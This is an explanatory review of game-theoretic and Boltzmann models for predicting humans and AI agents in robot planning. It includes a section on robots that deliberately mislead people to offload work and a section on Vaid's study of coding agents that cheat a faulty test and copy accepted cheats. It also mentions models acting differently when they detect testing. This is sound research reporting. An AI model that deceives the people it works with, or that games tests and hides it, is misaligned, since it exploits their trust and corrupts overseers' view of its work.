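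Jain and colleagues planned for the whole distribution with what Peters calls a contingency game, in which the robot's plan branches when it expects to learn the other driver's aim. In the merging game, suppose that 80% of drivers are obliging and the robot leads. Merging at once costs 10.8 on average, and waiting costs 5. If a one-second delay, at a cost of 1, revealed the driver's type, the robot could merge in front of obliging drivers and wait for the rest. The average cost would then be 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.8. A planner that assumed it would never learn the driver's type would miss this option, and one that planned only for the most likely type would merge at once and collide with the stubborn drivers.

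This covers only the robot's uncertainty. In the intersection tests, the simulated driver knew where the robot was going, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with drivers who misjudge the robot's aims.

### Acting to find out

Instead of waiting for the driver to reveal something, the robot can provoke a reaction. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, work out which actions teach a leader most about a follower who chooses by the Boltzmann rule. They measure this by Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the unknown cost would noticeably change the follower's behaviour. At round t the leader chooses the action that minimises

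expected cost − ρₜ × information

The weight ρₜ shrinks towards zero, so the leader experiments early and later just uses what it has learned.

For example, suppose the robot completes a fraction s of a merge, and the driver then incurs a penalty of sθ for holding speed or 2 for yielding. The robot is trying to learn θ, whose true value is 10. If β is 0.5 and q is the probability that the driver yields, each encounter provides β²s²q(1 − q) units of information about θ.

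| How far the robot moves over | Probability that the driver yields | Information per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 0.0006 |
| 55% | 85% | 0.0095 |
| 100% | 98% | 0.0044 |

The robot learns little about θ from a small movement, because θ hardly affects how the other driver responds to it. It learns less than half as much from a full merge as from the middle option, because almost everyone yields to a full merge. To estimate θ with a standard error of 2, the robot would need about 26 encounters using the middle option or 57 using full merges.

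Even 26 is far too many for a stranger on a motorway. Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's estimates converge on the true costs, but this takes many rounds with the same follower, which is more realistic for a robot with a regular human partner. The leader must also know β and the general form of the follower's cost function, and the follower must see every action. In the example, a driver who failed to notice one probe in ten would seem to mind near misses less than they do. The model also leaves out followers who realise that the leader is testing them and act tougher than they are.

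### Robots that exploit trust

People also learn about robots from the robots' actions, so a robot can mislead them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, imagine a person and a robot setting a table. Both want more plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. In each of two rounds, either the person or the robot can bring up to two plates. Both earn 1 point per plate on the table, but carrying u plates at once loses the robot 0.2u² points or the person 0.25u² points. The person doesn't know that the robot's coefficient is 0.2, but thinks it is probably low.

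| The person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Doesn't know it, and trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Doesn't know it, and allows for tricks | 2, then 2 | nothing | 2.4 | 4 |

A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as if they already knew its costs, which would leave it no reason to pretend. When it comes back with one plate, they conclude that carrying is hard for it and fetch the other two themselves. The robot gains 0.4 points and the person loses 2. A suspicious person avoids this loss here only because they already have a good idea of the robot's costs. Even a fully rational person would have ended up carrying the plates if they had thought every cost from 0 to 1.5 equally likely.

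Misleading someone doesn't always hurt them. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, the robot began by pulling it the wrong way, to show that it didn't want to do the work. The simulated person took over, and both finished with lower costs than when the robot acted as if the person knew its aims. If the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the trick could leave the robot worse off.

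Losey and Sadigh also asked ten people to balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. In half the trials the robot always helped, and in the other half it started by knocking the pendulum off balance. People worked significantly harder with the second robot, although the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but their agreement that the robot shared their goal of keeping the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 with the first robot to 3.45 with the second, on a seven-point scale. The researchers count this as a false belief, because the second robot's objective did include keeping the pendulum upright. But its objective also included making the person do more of the work, so people who suspected that it differed from theirs were partly right.

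A robot car could use a similar trick by starting merges it doesn't mean to finish, so that drivers overestimate its determination to merge. This would work only until drivers noticed. In the merging game, a driver who knows that the car completes fewer than one in five of the merges it starts should hold speed. If the car's planner still assumes that drivers expect it to finish every merge, it will treat this sensible response as stubbornness or a mistake.

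## Robots that detect when their model of a person fails

Most of the planners described so far keep using their model of the other agent after its behaviour stops fitting the model. Some researchers have built robots that check the model while using it. The robots estimate β together with the cost function, and treat a low β under every candidate cost function as a sign that none of the candidates fits.

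### Estimating beta and the cost function together

The software stores a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of cost parameters and rationality parameter. When the person does h, it updates them all:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(h | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

Here P is the Boltzmann model, and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a person guides a robot arm that is carrying a cup past a laptop. The robot has one candidate cost function for keeping the cup low over the table and another for keeping it clear of the laptop. It has none for keeping the cup away from the person's body. The person can choose between three paths.

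| Path | Cost if the table matters | Cost if the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 4 |
| Wide of the laptop | 4 | 0 |
| Away from the person | 5 | 3 |

The robot considers two values of β, 0.1 and 1, and initially assigns a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations. After one demonstration, the probabilities are as follows.

| Explanation | After the low path | After the path away from the person |
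|---|---|---|
| Table matters, β = 1 | 57% | 1% |
| Laptop matters, β = 1 | 1% | 7% |
| Table matters, β = 0.1 | 26% | 42% |
| Laptop matters, β = 0.1 | 16% | 49% |

The path away from the person is a poor choice under both cost functions, so most of the probability moves to the lower β in either case. The probability that the laptop matters rises only from 50% to 56%. With β fixed at 1, it would have risen to 88%, even though the person wasn't thinking about the laptop.

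For this to work, θ needs a fixed overall size, because a low β might otherwise only mean that the weights were large.

### A drone and a coffee spill

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this reading of β in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). They called β model confidence, because a sensible person can look irrational to a robot that lacks an important fact. Their robot was a small drone crossing a room where someone was walking. The software modeled the person as heading straight for a known goal. As β fell, the forecast widened from a narrow band along that line to spread across the room. To stop old evidence from dominating, the software slowly evened out the probabilities it assigned to different values of β between observations.

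The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the version that estimated β with two that fixed it, at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill missing from the drone's model, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner, while both others came closer to the person. When people headed for a goal that was not on the drone's list, the three versions kept similar distances, but estimating β saved several seconds.

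These recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the model also assumes that people ignore it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of update on a real robot sharing a room with up to five people. Running the update on a graphics processor made it possible to predict one person's movements about 125 times a second.

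Faster predictions did not remove the frozen robot problem. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. The researchers reduced this caution by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. Some near misses still occurred, which they blame on tracking errors and on differences between the model and real people. They also noticed that people often adjusted their behaviour to the robot.

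### A robot arm that cannot represent what people want

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used β to decide how much a robot should learn from people. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot's cost function had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The software allowed for 19 sets of weights on these features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

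| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the software inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | the right weights, with a high β for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | no | a low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | no | for some people, a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | no clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

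The first two results are what the researchers hoped for. In the third case, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot was confident about the wrong cost function. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A larger hypothesis class would make the problem worse, because it is more likely to contain a wrong cost function that fits the demonstrations. The robot would then need many varied demonstrations to rule out all the wrong candidates.

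The last case is a false alarm. According to the robot's formula, the best path was to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them but counted as poor optimising under that formula.

When someone pushes the arm to correct it while it is moving, the full calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimated β from how efficiently the person pushed. Let u be the push, and u\* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Then

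β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose the robot knows only about distance from the table, and someone pushes with a force of 5. If 4.9 of that force points towards the table, the difference between the squares is about 1. If only 3 points towards the table, the difference is 16, so the estimated β is about one-sixteenth as large. The robot then changes its weights by less, because the push was probably about something else.

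In a test, 12 people each corrected the arm in four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each kind, the robot had the feature that the person was trying to correct. The researchers measured regret, meaning how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the ideal path. Estimating β gave significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but not when the robot had it (p = 0.9991).

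People also reported significantly less unwanted learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still cannot learn to hold the cup upright. It can only avoid drawing a false conclusion about the cup's height.

### A safety monitor at a roundabout

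Tian and colleagues designed a safety monitor for a robot car that, unlike the drone and the arm, models its interaction with a person as a game. The car's planner expects the other driver to best-respond. The monitor takes over the controls only when the car reaches the edge of a set of unsafe situations.

The full version of this set is called a backward reachable tube. It contains every combination of positions and speeds from which the other driver could force a collision within a given time, whatever the robot does. The software computes it by solving a game in which the driver's only aim is to crash into the robot. At each instant, the robot chooses the control that most increases the safety margin, and the driver chooses the one that most reduces it.

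Suppose the robot has pulled in just ahead of a driver going at the same speed. The robot can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the driver at up to 5. If both accelerate as hard as they can, the driver gains ½ × (5 − 2) × 2² = 6 metres in two seconds, so any gap below 6 metres is unsafe. If the monitor could rule out accelerations above 3, the minimum safe gap would fall to 2 metres.

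Tian and colleagues' monitor decides what to rule out as follows:

1. It considers two roles for the driver, leader and follower, and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). It updates the probability of each combination from the past two seconds of driving.
2. It averages over these combinations to predict the driver's possible paths for the next two seconds.
3. It drops the very unlikely paths, then finds the highest and lowest values of each control in the rest.
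4. It uses the unsafe set for a hostile driver who stays within those limits.

A driver who behaves like a follower is unlikely to accelerate hard at a merging car, so paths where the driver does this are dropped and the set shrinks. If the driver fits neither role, β falls for both roles, few paths are unlikely enough to drop, and the set returns to nearly its full size.

The researchers simulated three kinds of driver in a roundabout and on a highway, with 20 encounters for each test. The table gives the average number of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner.

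| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adjusted set | Highway, full set | Highway, adjusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with more noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, with constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred in any of these tests. Adjusting the set removed about 80% of the overrides with a modelled driver in the roundabout but, as intended, almost none with a distracted driver.

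In two further roundabout tests, the researchers removed one part of the monitor at a time. When they kept the two roles but removed the estimate of β, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs, because the monitor had to choose between leader and follower and a distracted driver is neither. When they kept β but assumed that the driver ignored the robot, there were no collisions, but the monitor overrode the planner for 24.7 steps even with a driver who followed the game model, which is no better than using the full set. This driver was perfectly rational, and the estimate of β was low only because the monitor used the wrong solution rule.

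The simulated followers were almost ideal for the monitor because they played the same game it used to interpret them. Tian and colleagues therefore also replayed 200 real encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. The adjusted set was much smaller than the full one, and the recorded cars entered it much less often. Some still did, so the monitor would have interrupted some ordinary human driving. The recorded cars could not respond to an intervention, so the replay cannot show how many crashes the monitor would prevent.

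### What a low beta leaves unexplained

A robot can infer from a low β that its predictions are poor, but not why. β may be low because the person is careless, cares about something the robot has no feature for, or hasn't seen the robot. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing cost function from a wrong choice rule. The robot therefore can't tell whether it would help to leave a wider margin, sound its horn or add a new feature.

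Lowering β also widens the forecast without shifting it toward the path the person actually takes. If a robot's model includes a coffee spill, a detour around the spill is as predictable as a straight walk. A robot whose model omits the spill and that lowers β instead will spread its forecast to both sides of the straight path. It may then leave too much room on one side while still underestimating the probability of the actual detour.

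The warning also comes only after the person has done something odd. In the cup example, suppose the robot knows that the table matters and is unsure only about β. Each low path multiplies the odds of β = 1 over β = 0.1 by about 2.2, and each path away from the person divides them by about 40. After ten low paths, the robot would need to see three paths away from the person in a row before β = 0.1 became more probable. Gradual forgetting, as in the drone's software, shortens this delay. If forgetting kept the probability of β = 1 at or below 95%, one such path would be enough.

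Forgetting earlier behaviour can't help if that behaviour didn't test the model. When the robot in the merging game waits, a driver holds speed whether or not they have seen it. The robot may therefore become more confident in its model while following an inattentive driver, and discover the problem only when it merges.

### A separate beta for each feature

A person may also attend to one part of a task and neglect another. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. To allow for this, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, gave each feature φᵢ its own βᵢ. In terms of costs, the probability of a path becomes

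P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path))

Each βᵢ appears only multiplied by the weight θᵢ. If someone cares a lot about the laptop but gives it little attention (θ = 4, β = 0.1), their demonstrations will look the same as those of someone who cares little but is fully attentive (θ = 0.4, β = 1). More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, so the robot has to ask the person.

The software decides what to ask about by looking for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because people usually keep a feature steady when they are controlling it. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the person did or did not pay attention to the feature. A language model screens out features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

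In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing the behaviour it had learned, or by naming the neglected feature. The researchers used a normalised scale to score the paths the robot preferred after each round. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour.

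Much of this benefit came from how the software used the new demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the software assigned that feature a high β and the others a low one. Without this step, the score fell by 0.017 even though people had heard the explanation. When the researchers applied the same step to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by telling the researchers what people were attending to. It did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could find the neglected feature itself.

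Demonstrations are tiring, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people choose between two simulated paths instead. The robot discarded what it had learned about the neglected feature, kept the rest, and chose the pairs of paths expected to reduce its remaining uncertainty the most. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, its score after five questions was 13% higher than with a standard method. In a study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the result.

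In simulations with a single neglected feature, the score with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because focusing on that feature for too long produced answers that no longer showed how to balance it against the others. If the software mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it threw away correct information and had to learn it again.

Both methods start with a list of features, so they can identify a listed feature that people taught badly but not one that is missing from the list. To detect a missing feature, the robot still depends on a sign that nothing on the list explains the person's behavior, such as Bobu and colleagues' low β.

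### Other ways to adjust caution

Many methods still require the designer to choose β. In grid-world tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that slightly underestimating a person's rationality seemed to do less harm than overestimating it. Outside robotics, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the expected reliability of each human judgement used to train an AI model.

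Robots can also adjust their caution without β. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a robot that changes its safety margin at every step, according to the uncertainty in a model of human behaviour learned from pedestrian data. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a safety filter measures how far a learned model's predictions differ from what the robot then observes. In one test with a simulated robot arm, it intervened earlier than other filters and prevented a failure. Like an estimate of β, this filter needs some prediction error before it can react.

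### The price of assuming the worst

A robot could avoid relying on any of these estimates by always planning for the worst case. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, using the full unsafe set also prevented every collision. But when drivers followed the model, adjusting the set raised the robot's reward by 28% in the roundabout and 24% on the highway. In one example, the car using the full set abandoned a merge even though the other driver was making room for it.

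Even the full set depends on the designer's assumptions about how hard the driver can accelerate and steer, and on the robot measuring both cars' positions and speeds accurately.

In the merging game, a planner that assumes the worst always waits. A planner that merges whenever it is confident does better on average only if fewer than about 8% of its merges fail, the limit found earlier. If the penalty for a failed merge were 5,000 instead of 50, the limit would be about 0.08%.

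Twenty clean runs are too few to support either figure. A monitor that failed in 8% of merges would get through 20 without a failure about one time in five. To be 95% sure that the failure rate was below 0.08%, researchers would need about 3,700 merges without a failure.

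## Language models and other AI systems as players

The assumption that agents minimise a cost function seems to fit an AI agent better than a person, because the AI agent's developers used one to train it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting its parameters to reduce the prediction error. They then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Training optimises these objectives, but the trained system may not pursue them in a new situation. Suppose developers train a software driver on the driver's costs in the merging game, and every merging car in the training data signals first. A driver that compares the costs of its options will get a perfect score, and so will one that yields to any flashing indicator. If a robot then merges without signalling, the driver that compares costs will yield, but the one that looks for an indicator will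 hold its speed. Similarly, training the self-play agents in *Overcooked* on the right score did not teach them to work with people.

A planner therefore needs the cost function that best predicts the trained system's choices, whatever the training objective was.

### Choices in a single letter

In one narrow sense, language models fit the Boltzmann model exactly. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score uᵢ for every possible next token i, then draws one with probability

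P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is a standard economic model of noisy choice, with the scores as utilities. If −uᵢ is the cost of a token, it is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/τ.

The scores alone predict nothing, because they can change whenever the prompt does. They are preferences only if they depend on what the options are and not on how the options are presented. Buchanan and Foster tested this by having 12 models choose between investments, answering with a single letter and without reasoning first. Every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, and most of the models rarely or never had circular preferences.

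When two letters stood for the same investment, most models strongly favoured one letter. On a scale where 1 means treating the letters equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000. Adding a third, clearly inferior investment also changed the odds that models would choose one of the original two over the other.

Buchanan and Foster note that favouring a letter is harmless when the options are identical. It matters when the options are close in value but not equal. Suppose that being listed first adds 2 to an option's score, and that the option listed second is better by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the worse option 73% of the time. If the better option is listed first instead, the model picks it 95% of the time.

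The researchers also showed that training can give a model a chosen cost function. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to reproduce the choice odds implied by a target risk aversion of 0.0045. They then estimated its risk aversion at 0.00456 from its choices between new pairs of investments. These choices were of the same kind as those in training, so the result doesn't show that the trained risk aversion would carry over to other decisions.

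### Preferences over tasks and outcomes

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of tasks to 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each model start work on the task it chose. More capable models had fewer circular preferences when the tasks were questions to answer (r = −0.67). When the tasks were professional assignments, the researchers found no significant trend after excluding models that strongly favoured an option because of its position.

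Some of the preferences were surprising. Given a choice between a short and a long version of the same job, the models tended to choose the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of the same length, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models, although developers have good reason to reward models for finishing tedious work. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's estimates, they would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

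Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the training objectives don't readily explain them. The researchers could not test versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so the origin of the preferences is uncertain. Still, a planner that based its cost function on the developers' stated aims would have mispredicted many of these choices.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so the share of comparisons that A wins should never fall as A improves.

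| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compared two versions directly, they picked the better one at least 98% of the time.

A model that fails often may still be fairly predictable, because one small dip in the win rates counts as a failure and the rates mostly rose as they should. The choices also had no consequences. But a single β would describe these failures poorly, because they depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on average for outcomes about life and species, and 39% for outcomes about personal freedom.

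An optimiser also needs consistent beliefs, because if its probabilities contradict each other, it has no single expected utility to maximise. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability a model gives an event matches the weighted average of the probabilities it gives that event in each possible circumstance. Consistency varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models.

### Play in games

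*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's moves in repeated games with its stated beliefs about its opponent. A best response to those beliefs would have raised the model's expected payoff in 8.5% of trials in games with two actions and 28.1% of trials in games with three. In these trials, either the model failed to optimise given its beliefs, or its stated beliefs were not the ones behind its moves.

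*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models received information about how similar the other player was. Cooperating with a similar player can make sense if the two are likely to choose alike. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating yields 3p points on average and defecting yields 5 − 4p. Cooperation is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

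An optimiser would switch abruptly at that point, and Gemini models did switch more sharply at higher reasoning effort. But the switching point should also depend on the payoffs, and would rise to 83% if a lone defector got 10. The models' cooperation rates stayed much the same across the payoffs tested, and fell when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Both results suggest that the models were following a learned rule about similarity more than calculating, although small changes in payoffs would move the switching point only slightly.

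Some effects of wording on a model's choices are reasonable. In *SODE* (2026), a reasoning model cooperated more steadily with a generous partner when a repeated game was presented as a long-term relationship, which makes sense if the wording led the model to give future rounds more weight. The effect of assigning a role is harder to justify. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 finding by Wen that giving a model a role such as "economist" made its choices much less consistent with GARP, the economists' test of whether any stable utility function fits a set of choices.

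Models can also respond sensibly to incentives. In *CoopEval* (2026), GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of a game in which players contribute to a shared pot, even when more rounds would follow. But when players could propose and accept contracts, one well-designed proposal often got every agent to cooperate.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tried to estimate a cost function with named weights. They used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake, which the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The language model chooses the speaker's reply from eight remarks. If the true rating is s, the psychologists' model gives remark u the probability

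P(u | s) ∝ exp(α[ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre])

Here α has the same role as β, and each ω is the weight on one aim. U_inf measures honesty as the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. U_soc measures kindness as the average rating the listener infers. U_pre measures self-presentation, and is high when the listener can tell what mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to show. That mixture, φ, runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty.

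The next table leaves out appearances and uses invented numbers for a one-star cake. The last three columns give each remark's total score when honesty has 80%, 50% or 30% of the weight and kindness has the rest.

| Remark | Chance the listener infers one star | Average rating inferred | 80% honesty | 50% honesty | 30% honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.77 |
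| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.3 | −0.50 | **0.55** | 1.25 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | **1.98** |

The researchers inferred the weights that best explained the remarks each model chose. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and some models without reasoning. All are now well behind the frontier, so the method is more interesting than the particular weights. The reasoning models had a φ about 0.2 higher, meaning they presented themselves as more honest. But for Google and OpenAI, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

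Instructions had a large effect. When the prompt asked for an assistant that makes people feel good, φ and the weight on honesty fell, and the weight on appearances rose. People given similar instructions changed less. Weights estimated under one prompt may therefore predict behavior poorly under another.

The estimates also depend on the list of aims. If a model avoids harsh words for some other reason, that may appear in the estimates as kindness. The researchers assumed that each extra star pleases the listener equally, and they asked the language models what the remarks mean. On data not used in the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This shows that the fit captured something, but not that it is better than another explanation.

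Murthy and colleagues also gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, the same further training on human or AI feedback. Qwen ended up weighting honesty more than Llama did, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method. A planner may therefore need different cost functions for two agents even if their final stage of training had the same objective.

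### What a perfect optimiser might do next

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer could predict about an AI's behaviour after its environment changes, if the AI really were an optimiser. They assume that the AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. They also assume grounding, which means that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. Before the change, the observer can see the utility the AI obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

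In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. At first, 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts all of these patients at level 1.

The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at level 1, and hidden factors, such as attitudes to health, might affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. The AI could therefore believe anything about these patients, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice.

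| | Known recoveries at level 1, as a share of all patients | Possible recoveries among the other 60% | Success rate the AI might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0–60% | 40–100% |
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 0–60% | 20–80% |

The advantage it sees in treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice. In this simple case, the smallest possible advantage of decision d over d\* is

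P_d(level 1 and recovery) + P_d\*(level 1 and no recovery) − 1

The observer can rule out d\* only if this is positive. At the same success rates, that would require more than two-thirds of patients to have started at level 1.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues a proxy that registers at least 90% of real recoveries, the limit is −0.64. If the AI knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule anything out. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range again.

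A new planner in a robot car changes the environment for other drivers in the same way. Even if the designers know a software driver's cost function exactly, its past behaviour doesn't show what it predicts will happen in situations the old planner avoided.

### Agents that copy a cheat

An AI agent's behaviour can also depend on what it has seen other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report an impossible task. When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

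Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, again using gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any "accepted" labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid planted one cheater in each network but did not otherwise randomize whose neighbours cheated, so this comparison alone can't prove that the agents influenced one another. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the shared record are stronger evidence. For another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

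A richer cost function could account for this by making the cost of cheating depend on what the agent has seen. In the Boltzmann model, a rise from 4% to 94% means that seeing an accepted cheat lowers β times the relative cost of cheating by about 5.9. But that number would combine several effects, because an accepted cheat shows the agent how to cheat and that cheating works, and may also suggest that the team allows it.

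Vaid's other experiments suggest that no single effect explains all the cheating. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without an example to copy. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The extra term might also fail to carry over. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A cost function that depended on everything an agent had read could fit both results, but it could also fit almost any other result. To be useful, it would have to depend on a short list of influences fixed in advance, and predict behaviour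 in networks that the researchers had not used to fit it.

### What a planner can assume

Treating AI agents as optimisers is most justified when one option is clearly better. Models reliably rejected investments that were worse in every respect, and reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent at every size. If an AI driver assigns a penalty of 10 to holding speed and only 2 to yielding, it is reasonable to predict that it will yield. It is less clear whether it would be more reliable than a person, because the studies of investments, tasks and outcomes did not give people the same choices.

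The case against assuming that language models act rationally is that their choices also depend on things most cost functions leave out, such as the order of the options, an assigned role or another agent's example. Copies of a model are likely to share these weaknesses, so their errors may not average out as independent human mistakes would.

Suppose AI drivers failed to yield as often as the agents in Vaid's networks cheated, which was 2% of the time normally and 44% after a neighbour had cheated. (The coding experiments don't show how often this would happen in traffic.) In the merging game, the robot's average loss from merging would be 2.0 in front of an ordinary driver and 22.6 in front of one that had seen another driver fail to yield, compared with 5 for waiting. If one driver in five had seen this, the overall failure rate would be 10.4%, and a planner given only that rate would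 always wait. A planner that also had data on what each driver had seen would wait for that one driver and merge in front of the other four, which would reduce its average loss from 5 to 2.6.

A planner's designers may be able to measure an AI agent's behaviour directly, by running the same model many times in the situation they expect, with the same instructions and recent history, and counting how often it takes each action. To do this, they need the agent's exact model and prompt, which a company is unlikely to have for a competitor's cars. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

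Without that access, a Boltzmann model fitted to the agent's past behaviour is a reasonable starting point for familiar situations with a clear best choice. When the choice is close or the situation is new, the planner should allow for actions other than the one the model predicts.
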